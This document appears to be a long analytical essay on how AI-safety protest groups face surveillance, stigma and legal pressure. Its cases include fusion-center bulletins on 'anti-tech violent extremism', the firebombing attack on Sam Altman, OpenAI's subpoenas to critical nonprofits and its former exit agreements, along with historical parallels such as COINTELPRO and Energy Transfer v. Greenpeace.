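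Stigma can drive people away from a movement without changing their minds about the issue. Someone who says "I'm not a feminist, but..." usually goes on to agree with some feminist demand.

In the AI debate, calling someone a "doomer" is often a way to ridicule them, and calling them an "extremist" can stigmatize them. Silencing is harder to show. Only one news outlet came to the opening of Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, but that would be silencing only if someone had kept the others away.

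Critics can fairly argue that PauseAI exaggerates the danger, or that Stop AI gave a dangerous man a leading role, because evidence could support or refute either claim. Criticism becomes stigma when the critic applies it to people it doesn't fit, for example by treating everyone who wants a pause as a possible arsonist. A real security response starts from evidence about a particular person or plan, and mostly consists of protecting whoever is at risk. Sincerity doesn't distinguish security from stigma, because a police analyst can honestly fear violence and still cast suspicion on thousands of harmless people.

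### COINTELPRO and TigerSwan

The best-documented case of covert monitoring is COINTELPRO, a set of FBI programs that ran from 1956 to 1971. It first targeted the Communist Party and later the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black political groups and the student left. The public learned of it after burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed them to newspapers. A Senate committee under Frank Church later counted 2,370 actions that FBI headquarters had approved. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and friendships, contacted activists' employers and forged evidence that loyal members were informers. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. a recording made with hidden microphones and a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

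One of the stolen files recommended interviewing more activists because this would "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles" and convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". So the interviews were useful to the FBI even if nobody told the agents anything. Activists who suspect an informer speak less at meetings and are warier of newcomers. The group spends time on vetting, and if it vets badly it throws out loyal people. Such suspicion hurts a mass movement more than a small cell, because a mass movement can grow only by letting strangers in.

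Starr and colleagues (2008) interviewed people from dozens of American social justice organizations, who reported all of these harms: lost members, wasted hours and a culture of suspicion. But most of the interviewees had stayed active, and they may have blamed surveillance for losses that had other causes. COINTELPRO's effects are also hard to separate from other causes. The student left fell apart around 1970, when the FBI was working hard against it, but it was also splitting into factions and the US was withdrawing troops from Vietnam.

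The monitoring also produced little evidence of crime, at least in the case a court examined most closely. Between 1960 and 1976 the FBI used about 1,300 informants against the Socialist Workers Party, some 300 of them party members. In 1986 a federal judge found no evidence that any informant had reported planned or actual violence or espionage, and awarded the party $264,000.

TigerSwan is a private security company founded by US special forces veterans. Energy Transfer, the company building the Dakota Access oil pipeline, hired it in September 2016 to deal with protests near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota. The journalists Alleen Brown, Will Parrish and Alice Speri published more than a hundred of its internal documents the next year. TigerSwan's staff called the protesters "an ideologically driven insurgency with a strong religious component" and compared them to jihadist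 fighters. They watched the camps from the air, followed social media, sent in people under false identities and shared what they learned with police. They also used the surveillance to discredit the protesters. In one report, staff wrote that exploiting the rifts between Native and non-Native protesters, and between peaceful and violent ones, was "critical in our effort to delegitimize the anti-DAPL movement".

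Police cleared the main camp in February 2017, and the pipeline was carrying oil by June. TigerSwan may have contributed, but the more obvious cause is that President Trump took office in January and pushed through the permit the Army had refused in December. North Dakota's licensing board sued TigerSwan for working without a license, and the company settled in 2020 for $175,000 without admitting wrongdoing. In Earl's classification, TigerSwan's work was private and covert control of protest, and it became public because a contractor leaked the documents.

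### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026 *WIRED* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers (offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence). According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, the agencies had written a growing number of reports that appeared to connect hostility to AI with possible terrorism. The agencies used the term "anti-tech violent extremism", which *WIRED* could not find in any public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism.

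Analysts at New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote that AI could in the next five years bring "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". They also cited Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group with extreme beliefs about AI. Investigators have linked the group to several killings, whose victims include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent but nobody from an AI lab. Staff at several other fusion centers were following town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that a bulletin in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists might carry out "pre-operational planning" around technology sites.

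More detail is public about one bulletin, apparently produced on December 4, 2025 by the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) quotes its central judgment that domestic violent extremists are "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. The analysts had found online posts about burning data centers down, a meme about sabotage, and an anarchist blog's call for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. They conceded "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any site near Philadelphia. Even so, their list of signs that the threat was rising included boycott calls, "more disruptive First Amendment activity" and extensive criticism of higher utility bills.

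The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* adds that the analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat, and that about three of the bulletin's 13 pages covered data centers. The newspaper could not independently verify the bulletin. A police spokesperson declined to discuss it but didn't disown it, and said such assessments give police "situational awareness" and don't treat lawful protest or protected speech as a crime.

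Critics infer more. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, told The Intercept that the police seemed to be hyping a threat "where there may be no threat at all". Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told *WIRED* that suspicious activity reports are "incredibly unreliable" and let officers see what they want to see. Others object that the agencies' lists include behavior that is ordinary at any protest, such as taking photographs or attending demonstrations. These worries have a precedent in Pennsylvania, where the governor apologized in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

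The FBI replied that it investigates people who "commit or intend to commit violence and criminal activity" amounting to a federal crime or a threat to national security. It had no further comment. The statement covers the FBI's own investigations, so it doesn't explain why local analysts were following budget meetings.

Hetznecker's criticism of the indicators seems right to me even if one takes the risk of violence seriously, as one should after April 2026. 

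Suppose ten million Americans post angrily about AI and ten of them would attack someone. A method that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest still flags about 100,000 harmless people, or roughly 11,000 for each attacker it catches. Flagging people for anger about electricity bills is far less precise. Posts that name a target, a date or a weapon would narrow the search much more.

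### The presidential memorandum

Much of the alarm about these documents comes from their timing. In September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (The White House, 2025). The memorandum orders the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate political violence and the people who fund and organize it. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads behind such violence.

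The memorandum doesn't mention AI, technology or data centers. Gizmodo treats it as background to the agencies' new interest in AI critics, but no order connecting the two has come to light. On December 4, 2025, the attorney general sent prosecutors and federal agencies instructions for carrying out the memorandum, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. The Philadelphia bulletin has the same date, so the analysts there are very unlikely to have been following them.

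Two provisions of the memorandum could still affect AI groups. Trump told the attorney general to make sure that domestic terrorism priorities include "politically motivated terrorist acts such as" rioting, assault and trespass. Stop AI's members have committed trespass, but federal law defines domestic terrorism as acts dangerous to human life, which doesn't cover sitting in front of a locked office. Trump also told the tax authorities to ensure that no tax-exempt organization directly or indirectly finances political violence. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum puts nonprofits and activists on a list of internal enemies. The memorandum works as channeling if it leads a foundation's lawyers to question whether a grant to a protest group is worth the risk, even if the foundation never loses its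 tax exemption.

### Monitoring by companies

Private firms are selling services based on the same fears. Boguslaw (2026), an investigative reporter for *The American Prospect*, obtained a March 2025 pitch from the intelligence company RANE to the federal energy regulator, offering an assessment of "anti-technology sector sentiment". Kroll, a larger competitor, advertises intelligence on activism and labor tensions to data center operators. Liferaft, owned by the security company Securitas, analyzed thousands of posts for a July 2026 report on threats to AI infrastructure and executives. Liferaft warned of a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric", which would describe the early stage of nearly any movement, peaceful or not. These firms earn more when clients are worried, so their estimates of the threat deserve some skepticism.

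Anthropic also does some of this work itself. Boguslaw reported in September 2026 that its security staff use alerts from the company Samdesk to follow protests near executives. In one case, they learned an hour ahead that organizers had moved a protest to an earlier time, and they took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. This is hard to object to, because the protest went ahead and nobody had to confront anyone. Anthropic also keeps a list of "persons of interest" and reports some of them to police. One was a man who had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". He later said he was joking.

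An Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist is more troubling, because it lists "activism" among the global threats to track, between crime and attacks by foreign states. The word may refer only to protests that could endanger staff, but the advertisement does not limit it to those, and Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. There is no evidence that the company has infiltrated a group or tried to divide one, as TigerSwan did.

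Company and police monitoring could become even harder to tell apart. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes a months-long push to have the US government designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, which would make it easier for AI companies and federal police to exchange information. Boguslaw's unnamed sources expect the designation to be used largely to watch critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called for the designation in August, argues that so many essential services now depend on AI that its failure would be a national emergency. The group has often supported stricter rules for AI companies, so it is unlikely to be leading a campaign against their critics. The designation could still lead to the surveillance that Boguslaw's sources fear, whatever its supporters intend.

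### The threats of 2025 and the attack of 2026

The security concerns have a real basis. On November 21, 2025, callers told San Francisco police that Stop AI cofounder Sam Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, a fellow Stop AI leader, and had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence during their dispute. Stop AI said it had warned the police and AI companies about him. He never appeared at the offices, and he was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case in April 2026. The lockdown fits the description of a security response well because it followed a specific threat from a named person and restricted nobody's protest.

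The attack on Sam Altman came on April 10, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in a federal complaint that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a destructive device at two neighboring San Francisco houses owned by the same victim, then tried to set fire to the headquarters of the victim's company. The device, a Molotov cocktail, set an outside gate on fire. At OpenAI, he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and told guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that discussed AI's danger to humanity and listed AI executives' names and addresses.

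Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, which in U.S. law includes firebombs. The U.S. Attorney's Office also alleges that he traveled to the city to kill the chief executive (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The U.S. attorney, quoted by KEYT, said his office would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that they were meant to change public policy or coerce officials. In the state case, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on May 5 (Newsday, 2026).

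His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defense wasn't pursuing this for now.

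Moreno-Gama had some contact with both protest groups. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he was never a member. On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says it answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack.

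### Do warnings of extinction radicalize people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, holds the movement partly responsible. She doesn't accuse PauseAI of advocating violence. Her argument, as she put it to Goldman, needs roughly these steps:

- Prominent activists and writers keep telling the public that AI will soon kill everyone.
- Some young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose take this literally.
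- A person who believes it may conclude that violence is justified, even if nobody recommends it.
- This has already happened, as the OpenAI lockdown and the attack on Altman show.
- The people who spread the warnings therefore share responsibility for the violence.

The claim about the message is mostly accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Weiss-Blatt names, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kaufmyn spoke of extinction within one to three years. PauseAI usually presents extinction as a serious risk, not a certainty, but a frightened reader may not notice the difference. Some listeners may well be vulnerable, because any message that reaches tens of thousands of people will reach some who are unwell.

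The step from belief to violence is weaker. If extinction is coming because several companies and countries are racing, killing one executive won't stop it, and would probably turn the public against the people asking for a pause. Most activists believe the warnings and reject violence, partly for this reason. Weiss-Blatt can reply that she is predicting what a distressed person will do, who may not think it through. But then the warning is only one of the causes. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) argue that radical opinions and radical actions need separate explanations, because the great majority of people with extreme opinions never act on them and some who do act have no strong ideology.

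Moreno-Gama's document suggests that ideas about AI at least influenced whom he attacked. Nobody knows whether he would have attacked somebody else without them, and it is even harder to judge if the defense is right that he was psychotic. His question on Stop AI's forum suggests that he was already thinking about violence when he arrived, and he got no encouragement there. Kirchner fits Weiss-Blatt's account better, since he spent more than a year in a group organized around the danger of extinction. But his colleagues, who believed in the same danger, reported him.

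Even if warnings about AI slightly raise the risk of violence, whether people should keep giving them depends on whether they are true. If a dam may burst, the residents of the valley should be told, even though one of them might attack the engineer. An argument for stopping the warnings would also apply to the labs, since in 2023 Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such a risk of violence would still give activists a duty to take care in how they warn people. They can avoid exaggerating how certain or close the danger is, and avoid describing individual researchers as murderers.

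Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, thinks arguments like Weiss-Blatt's conflate different groups. He separates people who want to destroy technology by force from people who want regulation or a pause, and says it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the second group. He sees more danger in ignoring them. The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly said that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do".

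If Weiss-Blatt is right that organizing around extinction risk radicalizes people, violence should become more common as the groups grow. If Sizemore is right that it gives angry people an outlet, violence should be concentrated among people the groups turned away or never reached. Moreno-Gama's case gives some support to Sizemore and Kirchner's to Weiss-Blatt, but two cases can't settle the question. PauseAI's rules against violence and its vetting of volunteers make sense on either view.

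### The radical flank effect

A violent or disruptive fringe also changes how the public sees the rest of a movement, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The fringe may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it may discredit the whole cause.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with a combined 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics or aims the researchers varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more, although its description hadn't changed. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

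Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by surveying a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by two to three percentage points. Support for climate policies, which both groups ultimately want, did not rise comparably. The study had no comparison group of people who missed the news, so other events that week could have contributed.

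These results suggest that Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI a little, but the effect depends on people telling the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, whereas few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI. After the firebombing, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was on her way to meetings in Congress when she had to answer questions about a man who had no role in her group.

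There is less reason to expect a benefit from violence against people. Reading about an invented group's tactics is very different from seeing a real house on fire, and moderates can't be compared with a lone attacker as they can with a rival organization. Better evidence comes from Barcelona, where rioting broke out in May 2016 while a survey was under way. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) compared people interviewed before and after the rioting began. They found that it lowered support for the 15-M movement, a largely peaceful protest against austerity, by about 12 percentage points. That drop is several times the size of the gain that Friends of the Earth saw. It was smallest among the movement's core supporters, so a movement that looked only at its own members might not notice the damage.

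The attack on Altman happened between the March and July marches in San Francisco, and the July march was larger. So the attack clearly didn't scare off committed supporters, but the people most likely to have turned away are those who had never marched.

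## Subpoenas, lawsuits and silence agreements

A company can put legal pressure on a critic without winning a case. In an American civil suit, a lawyer can send people outside the suit a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, without a judge reviewing it first. The recipient has to search old emails and texts or pay a lawyer to object. Either costs money, which the sender usually doesn't have to reimburse.

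For a group with three employees, the lost time may hurt more than the legal fees, because the person answering the lawyers is often the one running the campaign. Donors may stop giving if their names could reach the company, and the company's staff may stop talking to the group. Insurers may refuse to cover an organization already in a dispute, so it would have to publish its next accusation without coverage.

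### SLAPPs and the laws against them

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit filed mainly to punish or stop speech on a public matter. The law professor George Pring and the sociologist Penelope Canan coined the term in the 1980s, after studying Americans sued for things like speaking at zoning hearings. The stated claim is usually an ordinary one, such as defamation or interference with business.

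The definition of a SLAPP depends on motive, which judges can rarely see, so anti-SLAPP laws test the merits of the claim instead. Under California's law, passed in 1992, a defendant can ask the judge early on to strike a claim that arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff then has to produce enough evidence to have a chance of winning at trial. If the plaintiff can't, the judge throws the claim out and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, accounts for much of the expense of a lawsuit, and it normally stops while the judge decides.

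Most US states now have a law of this kind, but they differ in strength. North Dakota had none when the company behind the Dakota Access pipeline sued Greenpeace there.

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, which had hired TigerSwan to deal with the protests at Standing Rock, sued Greenpeace in federal court in August 2017 under a law written to fight organized crime. A judge dismissed that case in February 2019, and the company sued again in state court about a week later. BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records, notes that critics have widely called the suit a SLAPP and that Energy Transfer denies it.

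In March 2025, a jury in Morton County, where the protests took place, awarded the company about $667 million. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) explains that the jurors blamed Greenpeace for inciting illegal acts against the company and publishing false statements about it. Judge James Gion cut the award to $345 million in October 2025 and made that figure final in February 2026. According to News From The States, Greenpeace also owes 11% interest from the date of the verdict, or about $38 million for each year the award goes unpaid.

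Greenpeace asked for a new trial in another county, arguing in part that many local people had bad memories of the protests and depended on the energy industry for work. Gion refused on November 2, 2026, noting that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and left the alleged legal errors for a higher court. Greenpeace (2026) announced the same day that it would appeal, so the judgment could still change.

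Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam under a European Union law meant to protect people from SLAPPs. Drugmand (2026) reported in *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* that the case was moving forward in June 2026. But North Dakota's Supreme Court had already sided with the company by four votes to one, according to 960 The Patriot's *North Dakota Supreme Court sides with Energy Transfer in Greenpeace fight*. In August, Gion ordered Greenpeace International to drop any claim in the Dutch case that the American suit had no legal basis, and barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict.

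Whether this was a SLAPP depends on which part of the definition one stresses. The suit persuaded a unanimous jury after more than three weeks of evidence, so it is hard to call baseless unless the appeal shows that the trial went badly wrong. But Energy Transfer's chairman, Kelcy Warren, said in a 2017 television interview that money wasn't his primary objective and that he wanted to send a message. A company can have a valid claim and also want to frighten other protesters. An anti-SLAPP law would have forced Energy Transfer to show its evidence early, which might have removed the weaker claims and left the stronger ones for trial.

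The company filed the suit when oil was already flowing, so the suit can't have neutralized the Standing Rock protests themselves. It could only affect later protests and organizations deciding whether to support other people's blockades. *Energy Transfer's SLAPP*, written by Bigda for Greenpeace International, argues that the attempt to suppress protest failed and strengthened collective resistance, but an organization fighting a judgment of this size has good reason to sound undefeated. The number of groups that have since declined to send trainers or money to a protest would be more informative. No frontier lab appears to have sued a protest group for damages. If one sued Stop AI, the group would have little money to lose, and the threat would matter more to its donors.

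### Why a subpoena is harder to stop

Anti-SLAPP laws let a defendant strike a claim. Someone subpoenaed in a lawsuit between two other parties faces no claim to strike, so they don't get the early test of merit or the near-automatic payment of legal fees that these laws provide.

The recipient of a subpoena still has some protection. In federal court, the recipient can send a written objection, usually within 14 days, and the sender then has to negotiate, give up or ask a judge to enforce the demand. The sender's lawyers must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient unduly, and a judge can penalize them if they don't. Courts have also held that the First Amendment limits forced disclosure of a group's donors and internal campaign messages. But a small group has to know about these protections, and generally needs a lawyer to use them.

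### The OpenAI subpoenas

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2025 it was trying to turn its business arm into a more conventional company. Elon Musk, a cofounder who now has a rival lab, had sued to stop the change. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of attacking the company, including through a "fake takeover bid" of $97.4 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about financing the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed on.

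According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), at least seven nonprofits said OpenAI's lawyers then subpoenaed them: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. All had criticized the company's restructuring.

Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's only employee, was traveling on August 19 when a process server came to his home in Oklahoma with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted to know who had funded the group, when and how much, and demanded all the group's documents and messages about OpenAI's governance and structure. The group had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company that drew on confidential talks with former employees. If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI could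 have learned who those employees were.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner with his wife that month when a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena. Encode had been working on SB 53, which was still before California's legislature. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced OpenAI's nine requests. Five were limited to dealings with Musk and a few others OpenAI linked to him, such as Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. One concerned attempts to buy OpenAI. The remaining three were much broader:

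- the names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates
- everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance or structure
- everything it had on SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI"

The third also covered messages that had nothing to do with Musk. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, noted that some of Encode's messages about the bill involved former OpenAI employees. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly got similar requests about the vetoed SB 1047 and a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

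Encode refused to hand over anything. Lawyers represented it for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that OpenAI hadn't responded since. Johnston also avoided producing everything, at least for now, but every insurer Johnston approached afterwards refused to sell The Midas Project legal insurance. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a single uninsured lawsuit could force it to close.

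### OpenAI's defense and the court's rulings

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding when it filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and that document requests normally start by demanding "all" documents before the two sides' lawyers narrow them. As for the deputy, Kwon said the law firm had used its normal delivery service, which had phoned Calvin beforehand. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard, as quoted by The Decoder, that the critics kept dodging the question of who funded them.

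No court appears to have ruled on Encode's refusal, but a magistrate judge ruled on related discovery in August 2025. After seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain, the judge reconsidered an earlier decision to allow it. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that questions about the bid and any part Meta played in it would have to wait. Calvin described the ruling as a rebuke of OpenAI's conduct in general. The ruling undercut several of the requests to Encode, but it didn't settle whether OpenAI could ask about SB 53.

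Musk lost the main case on May 18, 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict did not address whether he had organized OpenAI's critics.

### Ordinary discovery or intimidation?

Some of the facts support Kwon. In August, a federal judge had ruled that Musk must face OpenAI's claim that he was harassing the company, according to NDTV. If Musk had been paying OpenAI's critics, that would have been relevant evidence. Encode had voluntarily filed a brief in the case. It had also received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. The connection is weak, but a litigator would probably ask about it.

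The timing is less clear than Calvin suggests. The August subpoenas came while SB 53 was before the legislature, but the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on October 2, after the governor had signed the bill. By then, the pending decision that mattered to OpenAI was whether the attorneys general of California and Delaware would let it restructure.

Other facts are harder to explain as ordinary discovery. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology hadn't filed briefs in Musk's case. Page wasn't a neutral observer, since he had worked with several of the groups on an open letter. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. All three groups Page named had campaigned against the restructuring, but that was hardly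 suspicious in itself. Stuart Russell and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also signed the open letter against it, according to Fortune.

Kwon's point about the word "all" doesn't explain the breadth of the SB 53 request. The request would be nearly as broad without that word, because it mentioned Musk only as one example of what OpenAI wanted. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that such demands might suit a fight between two giant companies but were oppressive when aimed at nonprofits, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal costs.

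OpenAI may not have pursued Encode's documents because it accepted the objection, as lawyers often do, or because the demand had already burdened the group and OpenAI didn't need the documents. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a third possibility, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them. That would be more convincing if Kwon had apologized. The requests about Musk look like normal, if pushy, litigation, but the ones about SB 53 and every funder went well beyond what the case needed. Those broader requests would have burdened the groups whether or not anyone at OpenAI meant to intimidate them.

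The subpoenas don't seem to have neutralized the groups, though. Calvin kept quiet about the SB 53 request until the governor had signed the bill, but said this was to keep attention on the bill. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the new law by releasing a coding model, and that Calvin criticized the company's explanation. OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025, so the groups' main demand on that issue went unmet. But the attorneys general had agreed to the restructuring with conditions, and there is no sign that the subpoenas influenced their decision.

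Two kinds of damage from the subpoenas would be hard to see from outside. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained that the subpoenas were drawing attention away from the restructuring. And outsiders would not know if an employee read about the requests and decided not to contact The Midas Project. Activists have also used subpoenas to draw attention, as when Stop AI's defense subpoenaed Sam Altman, but Altman could easily afford a lawyer.

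### OpenAI's exit agreements

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas. According to Field, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might end his career. Achiam accepted that Musk was out to get the company, but warned against it becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the episode to the discovery in 2024 of how OpenAI had silenced departing staff, which he considered the company's most significant crisis to date.

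OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and often not to reveal that the agreement existed. Much of their pay was in equity, a financial stake in the company, and they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement. For some, that equity was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

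The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* that May. Within a day or so, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. But *Vox* then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released nearly all of them from the promise. It also removed the clause from its exit papers. An agreement like this can keep people silent even if the company never enforces it, because they fear that it might.

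Former employees spoke out much more after the withdrawal. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of frontier labs, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a judge to let them file a brief in Musk's case. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity", according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Under the old terms, signers could have lost their equity for statements like these. Other things had also changed, including the departure of several senior safety researchers, so the withdrawal probably explains only part of the increase. But the increase is good evidence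 that the agreements had kept at least some people quiet.

### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

Dismissal affects people who have already spoken out, and it is public, so their colleagues learn what the company won't tolerate. The main cases at Google and Microsoft concern contracts to provide Israel with cloud computing and AI, and have little to do with the risk of human extinction from AI.

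In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, by the organizers' count, about 50 in all. The organizers said some of them had only been watching. Google said it had confirmed that every one of them took part in the disruption. A company can reasonably object to people occupying an executive's office, but if Google fired bystanders, employees who broke no rules also had reason to fear for their jobs.

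The following month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed an internal letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google's dismissals over the sit-ins may have done less to channel dissent into milder forms than this suggests, because employees had written many letters before the sit-ins too, including a successful one against a Pentagon drone project in 2018.

Microsoft's dismissals did even less to stop protest. In April 2025 it fired Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer who had interrupted a speech by its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. Protesters disrupted more events that spring, and in August they occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four more employees within days. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit that had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. The protesters had wanted Microsoft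 to end all its work for the Israeli military, and Smith credited the decision to reporting by *The Guardian*. But this partial concession came about a month after the sit-in, and employees who had seen their colleagues fired could reasonably conclude that disruption sometimes works.

### Whistleblower law in 2026

Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking. That leaves a gap for AI researchers, because training a model that its own developers consider dangerous may be legal.

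SB 53 partly closes this gap in California. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Companies can't use contracts to prevent these reports, and the largest developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A safety researcher who goes straight to a newspaper gets no protection from this part of the law.

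European law goes further in protecting whistleblowers who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Those general EU rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers across the United States. Existing federal law already protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, and it has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public in November 2026. That law would help someone who said that Anthropic had lied to investors about safety, but not someone who simply thought its next model was too dangerous to build.

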